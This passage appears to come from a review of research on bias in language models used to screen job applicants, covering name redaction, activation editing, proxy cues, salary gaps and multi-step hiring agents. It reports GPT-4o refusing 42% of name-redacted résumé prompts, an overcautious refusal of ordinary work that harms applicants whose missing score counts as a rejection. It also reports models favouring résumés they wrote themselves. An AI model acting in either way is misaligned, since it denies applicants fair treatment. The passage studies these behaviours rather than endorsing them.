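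A model's stated opinion about older workers is also a poor substitute for an audit of its choices. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to agree or disagree with mirrored statements about the workplace, and all ten favoured older workers over younger ones. Yet Claude 2.0 disfavoured people over 60 when it had to make decisions, and Bone and colleagues found that post-training moved most models' choices against applicants over 45. The studies tested different models, so the comparison is loose.

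### Telling the model to ignore names, or removing them

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared two simple remedies in Japanese. They converted 60 real résumés to the standard Japanese format and made 24 versions of each, 12 with men's names and 12 with women's names. Five models scored every version from 1 to 10 for two jobs. Without a remedy, résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The difference was significant in every model except Llama 3.3 70B.

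The first remedy was an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender and judge only skills, experience and achievements. Overall, it made no meaningful difference. Measured in standard deviations, the advantage for women fell by about a quarter in GPT-4o, a fifth in Gemini 2.5 Flash and nearly half in DeepSeek-V3, where it was already small. In Llama, it grew. Unlike the experiment by Karvonen and Marks, this one included a prompt without an instruction, so the instruction's effect could be measured directly.

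The second remedy was software that replaced the name with a placeholder. It found every name, and nearly all of the advantage for women disappeared. This result was almost guaranteed, because the versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so removing it made them identical. The test confirms that the software works, but it can't detect bias from proxy cues.

Removing names also led GPT-4o to refuse to answer 42% of the redacted prompts, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. If an employer's software treats a missing score as a rejection, these applicants would be rejected because of a measure meant to protect them. Employers should therefore count refusals as well as scores when testing a remedy.

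### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks propose changing the model's internal processing instead of the prompt. As a model processes text, each layer represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. Earlier research found that models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers. If race has such a direction, one can adjust all the activations so that they no longer differ along it.

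The method has four steps, which the researchers carried out separately for race and gender in every layer:

1. Run the model on texts that signal one group and on texts that signal the other, and average the activations for each. Call the averages *r*₊ and *r*₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its usual spread (the standard deviation), so that highly variable numbers don't dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
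3. Find the point halfway between the two groups along this direction: *b* = ½ (*r*₊ · *u* + *r*₋ · *u*).
4. Whenever the model processes a new application, replace each activation *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*.

The product *v* · *u* measures how far an activation lies along the direction. Suppose the texts for one group average 2 and those for the other average 6, so the midpoint is 4. For an activation at 5.5, the formula subtracts 1.5 along the direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After the edit, every activation measures 4 along the direction, whichever group the name suggests. When the researchers set the value to zero instead, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. The midpoint is a more normal value for the model and does less damage.

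Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four open-weight models. It reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. They had calculated the directions from short invented profiles based on the dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, but the edit also worked on real résumés, with different companies and with the demand for top candidates. It also reduced a race gap that came from college names rather than people's names. Unlike an anti-bias instruction, which has to work anew in each prompt, the edit seems to carry over between prompts.

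The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to measure how much the edit reduced each model's general ability. The table also shows how many candidates each model accepted in the tests with company details, before and after the edit.

| Model | Change in MMLU score, in points | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
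| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks say that acceptance rates changed mainly because bias was corrected. This can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Raising the disfavoured group's acceptance rate to match the favoured group's increases the overall rate by half the gap between them. Even if the model had gaps of 12 points for both race and gender, the largest the researchers report, closing both this way would add at most 12 points. The overall rate rose by 13.5 points. The edit must therefore also have changed how the model judged candidates in general, perhaps because the direction for race or gender also encodes other information.

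With the basic prompt, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points, but most candidates already passed with that prompt. Checking whether the edited model still recognises a good candidate requires a positive control, which the experiment didn't include. An exam like MMLU can't show this. An employer would also have to set the pass mark again after the edit.

The edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer who uses GPT or Claude over the internet can't apply it. It also covers only the traits that someone has thought to measure. Karvonen and Marks edited the directions for Black versus White and for male versus female. Correcting the penalty for disabled candidates reported in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* would require finding a separate direction for disability.

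## Experiments on cues other than the name

Deleting the name removes the most obvious sign of an applicant's race or gender, but a reader can still combine weaker signs. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers, and a résumé contains five details that occur independently, each twice as common among women as among men. Any one of these details would reveal little, but together they make the odds that the applicant is a woman 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. This is how a simple classifier could still predict gender from Gaebler and colleagues' redacted teaching applications.

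A screener can also disadvantage a group without identifying its members. If it gives more credit for rugby than for netball, women will lose points on average even if the model never connects either sport with gender. Conversely, a model may be able to guess an applicant's gender but not use it. Researchers have to vary proxy cues and compare the results to find out whether the cues affect decisions.

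### One résumé in twelve versions

Keita and colleagues varied several cues together, since real applications rarely contain just one. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés in 24 occupational categories from a public collection and completed each in twelve versions, a male and a female one for each of six groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. The versions differed in:

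- the name and title, such as "Mr." or "Mrs.";
- the pronouns after the name;
- a clause about memberships and, for Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions, a language;
- descriptive words, consisting of an opening adjective, a leadership phrase and a sentence about colleagues.

For example, one candidate appeared both as Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

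Five models read every version in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. The regular recruiter had 4 to 10 years of experience, relied on intuition under time pressure and had no formal training in reducing bias. The senior expert had 10 to 25 years of experience, used standardised methods and had received fairness training. In each role, each model estimated a salary under three instructions, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. This came to nearly 1.5 million requests.

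When told to consider the whole profile, the models gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average in all ten combinations of model and role. The table shows the difference in dollars and as a share of the average for the female versions.

| Model | Regular recruiter | Senior expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $1,130 (1.4%) | $829 (1.0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | $899 (1.2%) | $756 (1.0%) |
| DeepSeek | $1,924 (2.3%) | $1,763 (2.0%) |
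| Llama | $2,082 (2.2%) | $2,715 (2.8%) |
| Mistral | $2,088 (2.1%) | $2,301 (2.6%) |

Before rounding, the range is 0.98% to 2.82%. The direction was also the same for each of the six racial and ethnic groups in every combination, or 60 results out of 60. These are weaker evidence than 60 independent results would be, because all six groups used the same gendered words.

The senior role, which described the recruiter as experienced and trained in fairness, narrowed the gap in three models and widened it in two, so it is not a reliable remedy. It had a larger effect on the overall level of pay, raising Llama's estimates by about $7,000 and lowering Mistral's by about $9,300. Many of Mistral's estimates for the senior role came from a separate run on a local copy of the model, which may account for some of the drop.

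Another instruction was to base the estimate on the name only. This widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations, including DeepSeek with the regular recruiter, where it grew from $1,924 to $3,486. The model still received the whole résumé, but it had been told to use the name. Keita and colleagues therefore treat this result as a stress test, and it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

Differences by race depended much more on the model. For the regular recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant in GPT-3.5 and none in Llama. On average, Asian versions ranked highest, while White and Native American versions ranked lowest. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to name the group, the answers were right for 8% of White versions and 48% of Native American ones, compared with at least 98.5% for the other four groups. The low ranking of White versions therefore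 can't be read simply as a penalty for being White. The models may have favoured applicants who clearly belonged to a minority, or the activities in their membership clauses.

Most of the five models are old by late-2026 standards. OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5, and the Llama and Mistral models are small enough for an employer to run cheaply on its own computers.

### Was it the name or the wording?

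Each male version had both a man's name and words such as "technical lead", so either could have caused the salary gap. Keita and colleagues separated their effects in a further experiment on 300 résumés, in White and Black versions. They combined a man's or a woman's name, title and pronouns with the words written for men or those written for women. Two of the four combinations paired the name of one gender with the words of the other.

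Let *S*(M, m) be the salary estimate for a man's name with the words for men, *S*(M, f) the estimate for a man's name with the words for women, and so on. The effect of the name is the average difference it makes with the words held fixed, and the effect of the words is the average difference they make with the name held fixed:

name effect = ½ [*S*(M, m) − *S*(F, m) + *S*(M, f) − *S*(F, f)]

word effect = ½ [*S*(M, m) − *S*(M, f) + *S*(F, m) − *S*(F, f)]

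Adding the two lines cancels the crossed versions and leaves *S*(M, m) − *S*(F, f), the gap in the main study. The experiment therefore splits the whole gap into a part due to the name and a part due to the wording. The table gives the results as percentages of the average estimate for the original female versions. "Name" includes the title and pronouns, and an asterisk marks effects that are not statistically significant.

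| Model and role | Name | Words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, regular | −0.41* | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek, regular | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama, regular | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral, regular | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior | −0.19* | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek, senior | 0.45* | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Llama, senior | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
| Mistral, senior | 0.47* | 2.85 | 3.32 |

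The words raised the estimate in all eight cases. In four of them, a man's name also raised it significantly, accounting for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The name had no significant effect on GPT-4o-mini's estimates, so the words alone can explain why they were higher for the male versions.

Part of the headline range of 0.98% to 2.82% therefore reflects wording, such as "people manager" instead of "technical lead", rather than a woman's name, and an employer might reasonably pay these two roles differently. A language model also generated the word lists, and no human raters checked how masculine or feminine the words seemed. However, earlier research on human writers has found that letters of recommendation describe women in warmer terms and men in more assertive ones. If résumés differ in the same way, women will receive lower estimates because of how they or others describe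 their work. How much lower depends on how often real résumés differ like this, whereas every pair in this experiment did by design.

### The same model, judged by different outputs

The lists of suitable jobs showed less evidence of a gender difference than the salaries did. With GPT-4o-mini as the regular recruiter, the top five jobs for the male and female versions of a résumé had an average overlap of 0.372, which is the number of shared titles divided by the number of different titles across both lists. Two lists of five score 0.25 if they share two titles and 0.43 if they share three, so the typical pair shared two or three. Some of the difference between the lists may be unrelated to gender, because a model can produce different titles when it receives the same request twice. The only clear gender pattern was that the model suggested managerial jobs slightly more often for the male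 versions.

In the written recommendations, the models generally used more adjectives of warmth and fewer of assertiveness for the female versions. The models may simply have been repeating words from the résumés. To check this, Keita and colleagues deleted the same gendered words from all versions of the recommendations. If they had removed from each recommendation only the words in its own résumé, even an unbiased model would have seemed to have a gap. The word "strong" occurred only in the male résumés, so it would have been deleted from the men's recommendations but left in the women's.

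For the regular recruiter, words written for men lowered Mistral's share of warm adjectives by 5.3 percentage points before this correction and by 2.1 points after it. In GPT-4o-mini, the effect fell from 3.6 points to a statistically insignificant 0.5, so most of it came from repetition. The name, title and pronouns had a significant effect on the adjectives in only one of 16 tests, where a man's name made the recommendation slightly less assertive.

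DeepSeek's recommendations gave little cause for concern, unlike GPT-4o-mini's. But for the regular recruiter, a man's name raised DeepSeek's salary estimates by about 1.5% and did not raise GPT-4o-mini's. An employer that uses a model for several steps of hiring therefore has reason to test each one, even if the model does well on the first.

### Languages, hobbies and ways of speaking

Proper redaction would remove the gendered names and titles used in that experiment. *Small Changes, Big Impact* tests cues that can remain. Its researchers, most of them in Singapore, generated one neutral résumé for each of 100 local job adverts. They then added a section with languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or White men or women. One version might list Mandarin and Hokkien, while another might list volunteering at a mosque. They made five variations for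 each of the eight groups, so every job had 40 such résumés plus the neutral one. They left out adverts that required a particular language, because a preference for Mandarin speakers, for example, might have been justified for those jobs.

The models could easily identify candidates' ethnicity and gender, with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The F1 score combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that group, and a perfect score is 1. Hobbies and activities revealed gender, and languages revealed ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash could still identify ethnicity when the researchers left only the languages, but when they removed those too, its score fell to 0.130, from 0.972 with all the details. Giving the same answer for everybody would score 0.10.

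The 18 models also used the added details in their decisions, tending to favour résumés with markers of Chinese and White men. This happened both when they compared a résumé with the neutral one and when they scored résumés separately. For the separate scores, the researchers counted how often each group's résumés received the highest score for a job. All 41 résumés should have tied, since they described the same qualifications. Asking the model to explain its decision did not reliably narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them.

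These markers are deliberately stereotyped, with building custom PCs and a robotics club on the men's lists and baking pastries on the women's. Most real applicants are harder to identify, so the near-perfect identification is closer to a worst case than an average one. A robotics club could also suggest technical skill, so a model might have a defensible reason to prefer it and still pass over more women. Employers can avoid both problems by hiding hobbies and activities when they are irrelevant to the job, though they would have to do the same with languages.

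A way of speaking is harder to remove from an application than a hobby. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 100 interview questions with confident and hedged versions of the answers. The hedged versions make the same points with phrases such as "I think" or "perhaps". The models rated them 25.6% lower on average.

This penalty is large, but it applies to hedging and not directly to a group. Its effect on a group depends on how much more often its members hedge. If women hedged in 30% of their answers and men in 20%, women's average rating would be about 2.6% lower (0.10 × 25.6%). An employer might also want confident answers from a salesperson, but the same penalty would be a mistake when hiring an engineer who has to report how certain a safety estimate is.

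### An average that hides opposite gaps

The main finding of *Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in *PNAS* in November 2026, is that results differ between occupations. The study had language models write the résumés as well as judge them. The original plan, preregistered in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), called for 45,000 CVs and three conditions, in which the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, told that the job seeker is a man, or not told the job seeker's gender.

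The main experiment had 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the United States, or 60 for each combination of model and occupation. Antipov (2026) lists the six models in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek 3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of them are much newer than the models Keita and colleagues tested.

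The models described women more often as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the gender from the wording 81% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that this figure applies to the experimental text and doesn't measure how well an employer could guess the gender of real applicants. Still, writing software may add signs of gender to a résumé even when the applicant has left them all out.

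In the screening stage, the average gap between men and women was close to zero. But in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, women scored about 2.7% lower than men and were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass a simulated first round. In occupations where more than 80% of workers are women, they outscored men by about the same percentage. Part of the gap came from the stated gender, because a model could score the same document differently when the researchers changed only that. The rest came from the wording the models had generated earlier.

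An average gender gap near zero can hide bias at individual employers. In an invented example, an engineering firm has 90 male and 10 female applicants, and a hospital hiring nurses has 10 male and 90 female applicants. The screener gives the majority group at each employer a 5-percentage-point advantage in the chance of an interview. The two gaps average to zero, although women are at a disadvantage at the firm and men at the hospital.

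| How the auditor averages | Gap in points, and group favoured |
|---|---|
| Both jobs count equally | 0 |
| Weighted by the number of female applicants | 4, women |
| Weighted by the number of male applicants | 4, men |

These averages are correct, but they don't show that female engineers and male nurses are at a disadvantage. A screener like this makes it harder for people to enter a field dominated by the other sex, and an auditor can see that only by looking at each occupation separately.

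Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues in SMC España's collection of expert reactions, *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), that these opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another, but his explanation warrants caution.

These findings fit well with Rozado's comparisons of two CVs, where the preference for women also tended to be stronger in occupations with more women. But women were chosen more often in all 70 occupations, including male-dominated ones, so the choice of jobs can't be the whole explanation.

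The same models recommended 1.6% less pay for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide, the difference was about $186. When only a name indicated gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4, one of the newest models tested, recommended more. Lower pay estimates for women are therefore not limited to the older models in the experiment by Keita and colleagues.

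Simple remedies for gender bias mostly failed. More detail about education and experience made the résumés of men and women more alike, but the bias in scoring remained. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the original gap.

### Résumés written by the screening model

The model used to write a résumé can also be a cue. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models favour résumés they wrote themselves, with a measured bias of 67% to 82% against human-written ones. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. For example, if 20% of the human-written résumés made the shortlist, about 25% to 32% of those written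 by the employer's model would.

The obvious objection is that the model may simply write better. Xu and colleagues controlled for the quality of the content, but two résumés that report the same career can still differ in how well they are written. One may put the relevant experience first and explain it more clearly, and a human recruiter might prefer that one too.

Comparing several models helps to separate quality from self-preference. Suppose models X and Y each rewrite the same résumé, and then both score the two results:

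| | Résumé written by X | Résumé written by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score from X | 85 | 80 |
| Score from Y | 82 | 83 |

Suppose model X prefers its own version of a résumé by 5 points and model Y prefers its own by 1. If X's version is better and both models score it higher by the same amount for that, the quality difference raises X's preference for its own version and lowers Y's equally. Averaging the two preferences cancels the quality difference and leaves a self-preference of 3 points, with X's version 2 points better.

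This calculation doesn't work for the bias against human writing, because the table has no scores from humans. X and Y might both give higher scores to the smooth style that language models produce, and the results would look the same as if those résumés were better. Human recruiters could supply the missing scores, though polish unrelated to the job may impress them too. The most convincing evidence would be whether applicants with model-written résumés do better at the work, which a simulation can't show.

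The advantage also affects fairness between groups. If applicants of one age or income group use the employer's model less often, they will be shortlisted less often, even if the model ignores every other sign of who they are.

### Measuring what the model rewards

Most of the experiments so far test whether a detail that shouldn't matter changes the result. The same method can measure how much weight a model gives to relevant details. On a platform that matches freelancers with projects, for example, an auditor can vary a freelancer's skills, daily rate and working arrangements independently, have the model score every combination, and work out how much each attribute adds to the score. Economists call this a factorial design, and the four-version experiment on names and wording is a small example.

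Here are invented scores for one freelancer, with and without a skill that the project needs, at two daily rates:

| | €400 a day | €600 a day |
|---|---|---|
| With the skill | 84 | 78 |
| Without the skill | 70 | 60 |

The skill adds 14 points at the lower rate and 18 at the higher one, or 16 on average. The extra €200 subtracts 6 points with the skill and 10 without it, or 8 on average. So if the rate has a roughly constant effect, the model treats the skill as worth about €400 a day. The client can compare this figure with what the skill is worth to the project.

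With more attributes, the auditor would normally fit a regression:

score = *a* + *b*₁ × skill + *b*₂ × rate + *b*₃ × remote work + …

Each *b* is the weight of one attribute. In real applications, better-qualified freelancers usually charge more, which makes it hard to separate the effect of skill from the effect of rate. Varying skill and rate independently removes this problem. The number of combinations grows quickly (five attributes with three levels each make 243). That is too many to ask a recruiter to score, but a model can score them all in minutes.

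Varying the name as well shows whether the weight of each cue depends on who the applicant is. Suppose the skill adds 16 points under one name and 8 under another. The average gap between the names could still be zero if unskilled applicants with the second name scored 4 points higher than those with the first, and skilled ones 4 points lower. A name-swap audit that reports only the average gap would miss that the skill raises scores half as much under the second name. Bertrand and Mullainathan found signs of a similar pattern in human employers, whose callbacks rose less with better résumés when the name was African-American.

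The weights describe the model's behaviour only for the prompt, kind of project and range of values the auditor tested. They also don't show what the right weights are. A client with a tight budget and one with an urgent deadline should value the same freelancer differently, so each has to decide how much a lower rate or an earlier start is worth before judging the model's weights.

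## Simulations of hiring agents that work in several steps

The audits described so far test a model's response to one prompt, but a hiring agent writes part of its own prompts as it works. It may summarise a résumé, discuss the candidate with another agent or record how earlier hires turned out, and then use that text in a later decision. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) define a recruiting agent as a system that keeps track of a case, gathers information with tools and adapts its next step to what it finds. They reviewed 40 works and warn that a score for the final output can hide earlier failures.

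Chance variation also adds up over several steps. If each of three independent steps gives the same result on a rerun 95% of the time, all three do so only 86% of the time (0.95³). Researchers have mostly simulated individual parts of hiring agents, not complete ones.

### Summaries that feed later decisions

Seshadri and colleagues measured how often a small edit removes a résumé from a similarity ranking, and they also had six language models summarise résumés. They changed the race or gender that each résumé suggested and compared the summaries on five automatic measures, including length, positive tone and amount of opinion. Up to 20% of their statistical tests showed a difference by race, and at most 3% showed one by gender.

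These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. The paper's worst-case estimate nevertheless treats the 20% as the share of shortlisted candidates whom the summaries would describe less favourably. The tests can't establish that share because each one compares averages over many résumés. A tiny difference affecting everyone could produce a statistically significant result, and a test could miss a large difference if it affected only a few people.

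To check that the measures were relevant to hiring, Seshadri and colleagues asked six recruitment professionals to choose between pairs of summaries that had been made to differ, for example in whether they included figures for the candidate's achievements. Most of the professionals had preferences, though not always the same ones, and all five measures detected the differences. The measures can therefore detect changes that matter to recruiters, but it is unclear whether recruiters would notice the smaller changes that names produce.

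Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, examined which part of a summary changes with the applicant's name. They built 1,073 résumés from standard US occupation descriptions, matched them with real job postings and gave each résumé eight names, one male and one female for each of four racial groups. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three factual sentences about the applicant's experience and a final sentence on how well it suited the job. Almost none of the summaries mentioned the applicant's name.

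On average, changing the name altered a summary's length by less than one word and had almost no effect on its tone. The factual sentences stayed largely accurate, but the final sentence sometimes described the applicant as having considerably more or less initiative. In the three open-weight models, these large changes were more common when the researchers changed the name than when they reran the same one. In GPT-4o-mini, they were about equally common in both cases.

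A large change in a classifier's score can reflect a difference in wording that looks small to a reader. In one of Llama's summaries for a chief executive post, an automatic classifier scored the final sentence 0.08 for initiative when the applicant had an Asian woman's name and 0.90 when the applicant had a Black man's name. The first version mentioned the applicant's ability to direct staff, while the second listed staff management.

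Nghiem and colleagues then tested whether such differences affect a later decision. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rated each applicant's fit from 1 to 10 after reading the résumé, only the final sentence of the summary, or the whole summary. With a pass mark of 6, suppose *k* of an applicant's eight versions pass. Eight versions form 28 possible pairs, so the share of pairs that receive different decisions is:

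flip rate = *k*(8 − *k*) / 28

If seven versions pass and one fails, the flip rate is 7/28, or 25%. The table gives averages over 5,000 sets of eight, using summaries written by Gemma.

| Model rating the applicant | What it read | Sets in which scores differed by 2 points or more | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Final sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
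| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Final sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

Some groups consistently scored higher than others when the models read the résumés. When GPT-4o-mini read only the final sentence, it no longer gave any group a detectable advantage, but its scores for the same applicant varied more. An audit that compared group averages would show an improvement, even though individual applicants' results had become less reliable.

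Most of this instability disappeared when the models read the whole summary, and GPT-4o-mini's decisions were then slightly more consistent than when it read the résumé. The final sentence still had some influence. In the tenth of cases where its attribution of initiative varied most, scores differed by 2 points or more 15.2% of the time with whole summaries, compared with 7.2% with résumés. An employer therefore has good reason to pass the facts to the next step along with the model's opinion of them.

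Some of the instability also came from ordinary variation between runs. Of the cases in which changing the name greatly altered the final sentence, 72% to 88% also showed a large change when the researchers reran the summary with the same name. The flip rates include this variation, so they overstate the effect of names. Because of the overlap, an employer can find most of the unstable cases by rerunning them, without knowing any applicant's race or gender.

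### One call or two agents

In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) compared having one model read an application alone with having two agents discuss it. They created a strong, a borderline and a weak résumé for each of 200 job postings, making 600 résumé-job pairs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each screened these pairs both ways.

In the one-call procedure, the model reads the posting and the résumé together. It gives one score from the employer's perspective and one from the applicant's, and the applicant advances if the two scores average at least 0.75.

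In the two-agent procedure, the employer's agent sees only the job posting and the candidate's agent sees only the résumé. The employer's agent asks about the requirements, such as experience with a particular database, and the candidate's agent can answer only with evidence from the résumé. Both agents update their scores as they talk. The discussion is limited to eight rounds, which can be extended to 12.

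The scoring rules also differ. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 average 0.75, which is just enough to pass in the one-call procedure. In the two-agent procedure, a high score on one side can't make up for a low score on the other. Software also rejects an applicant before any discussion if the résumé lists fewer than 10% of the required skills. This check stopped 203 pairs, 194 of them with weak résumés.

The table shows how many of the 200 applicants in each category advanced in the first run. Neither procedure advanced any weak résumés.

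| Model and résumé type | One call | Two agents | Advanced only by one call | Advanced only by two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, strong | 192 | 186 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, borderline | 8 | 50 | 0 | 42 |
| Opus 4.7, strong | 189 | 184 | 10 | 5 |
| Opus 4.7, borderline | 15 | 29 | 5 | 19 |

With Opus 4.7, the two-agent procedure advanced only nine more applicants, 213 instead of 204, but the two procedures gave different results for 39. Some of these differences could be due to chance, so Gao and Jiang ran both procedures three times on the borderline résumés, except the nine that the skills check had stopped.

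The two-agent procedure still advanced many more of the remaining 191 applicants. To compare selections of similar size, Gao and Jiang lowered the pass mark for the stored one-call scores to 0.590 for GPT-5.5 and 0.575 for Opus 4.7. They measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of applicants in both by the number in at least one.

| Selections compared | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
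|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the one-call procedure | 0.741–0.865 | 0.725–0.811 |
| Two runs of the two-agent procedure | 0.656–0.707 | 0.568–0.750 |
| One run of each procedure | 0.347–0.429 | 0.348–0.408 |

For comparison, two random selections of 50 applicants from the 191 would have an overlap of about 0.15. The two procedures' selections therefore overlap more than expected by chance, but much less than repeated selections by either procedure.

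The two procedures still select different applicants when only those who passed every run are counted. With GPT-5.5, 43 applicants passed all three one-call runs and 36 passed all three two-agent runs, but only 24 passed all six. With Opus 4.7, the numbers were 28, 20 and 12. Gao and Jiang tried every possible pass mark for the one-call average, and none came close to reproducing the two-agent selection. An employer that switches procedures therefore changes who passes in a way that adjusting the pass mark would not.

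An applicant who passes three times may not pass again. Gao and Jiang ran the procedures three more times on the applicants who had passed all of the first three runs. The table shows, for both models combined, how many passed all three new runs.

| Procedure rerun | Applicants both procedures had consistently advanced | Applicants only this procedure had consistently advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 34 of 36 | 11 of 20 |
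| One call | 29 of 36 | 31 of 35 |

The choices unique to the two-agent procedure were less stable. This was clear with GPT-5.5, where 7 of 12 passed all three new runs, but less certain with Opus 4.7, where 4 of 8 did. An applicant with an 82% chance of passing each run has about a 55% chance of passing three in a row, so the combined 11 of 20 is roughly what one would expect from applicants who are likely but not certain to pass each run. Overall, 80% of the consistent two-agent selections passed all three new runs, compared with 85% of the one-call selections. This difference is too small to conclude that the two-agent procedure is generally less reliable.

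Gao and Jiang also don't attribute the different selections to the discussion. The procedures differ in what each agent sees, how they combine scores and how much computation they use. The two-agent version averages 9.31 model calls per borderline applicant. A fairer test of discussion would give a single agent the same number of calls and the same decision rule.

The applicants are invented, so the study can't show which procedure chooses better employees. GPT-5.5 also wrote the résumés it later judged. Gao and Jiang did not analyse race or gender, so it is unknown whether discussion between agents reduces or increases the effect of an applicant's name.

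### Bias learned from feedback

In the experiments on summaries and two-agent screening, every run starts fresh, so a chance result in one doesn't affect the next. But an agent that remembers past hires can turn a chance result into a lasting preference. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a hiring game from psychology.

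The model plays a consultant to the mayor of an invented city, whose residents come from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a vacancy opens and four new applicants appear, one from each village. The model is told nothing else about them. It picks one, is told whether the person was a good fit and earns a point if so. The earlier rounds stay in the conversation. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

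The 20 jobs fall into four classes, according to whether people associate them with high or low warmth and high or low competence. Doctors are high in both, for example, and janitors are low in both. The stratification index measures how far the model sorts the groups into different classes. Let *p*(*g*, *j*) be the share of group *g*'s hires that are in class *j*. The entropy of these shares measures how evenly the group is spread:

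*H*(*g*) = −Σ *p*(*g*, *j*) log₂ *p*(*g*, *j*)

With four classes, entropy is highest when a quarter of the hires are in each, which gives log₂ 4 = 2. The index is the average shortfall from that maximum:

stratification index = 2 − average of *H*(*g*) over the groups

If all groups have the same kind of spread, the results are:

| Where each group's hires are | Entropy | Stratification index |
|---|---|---|
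| A quarter in each of four classes | 2 | 0 |
| Half in each of two classes | 1 | 1 |
| All in one class | 0 | 2 |

Fair random assignment scores 0.25 instead of 0, because each group gets only about ten hires, which rarely divide evenly. For example, a group with 5, 2, 2 and 1 hires in the four classes contributes 0.24. The index also measures only sorting, not exclusion. If a model hired only Tufas for every kind of job, they would be evenly spread and contribute 0.

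The human players, 200 American online participants rather than professional recruiters, scored 0.84. The frontier models, the most capable ones tested, averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 1.83, close to complete separation. Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more than older and smaller ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in models from late 2026.

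To check whether models already associated the invented names with certain jobs, Wu and colleagues had five models fill single vacancies without any feedback. Across 400 such choices, the index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Random assignment would score only about 0.02 with that many choices, so some models had slight initial leanings, although Wu and colleagues describe the scores as well below the level of random assignment. These leanings were far too weak to explain an average of 1.39.

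### Too little exploration

The main cause is that the models settle on a choice too early. Suppose the first doctor a model hires is a Tufa who succeeds. Another Tufa then looks like the safe choice for the next medical job, and since nine in ten hires succeed, the model may never try another group. If an Aima doctor fails, the model may stop hiring Aimas as doctors and so never get the results that would show the failure was bad luck. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, had already found that too little exploration can produce false stereotypes in people.

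Any assignment in this game earns an average of 36 points in 40 rounds, so a model loses no points on average by sorting the groups, and it has no reason to explore if it is only maximizing points. This may be why greater capability doesn't help. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw stronger inferences from past outcomes, and in this game that means drawing stronger inferences from noise.

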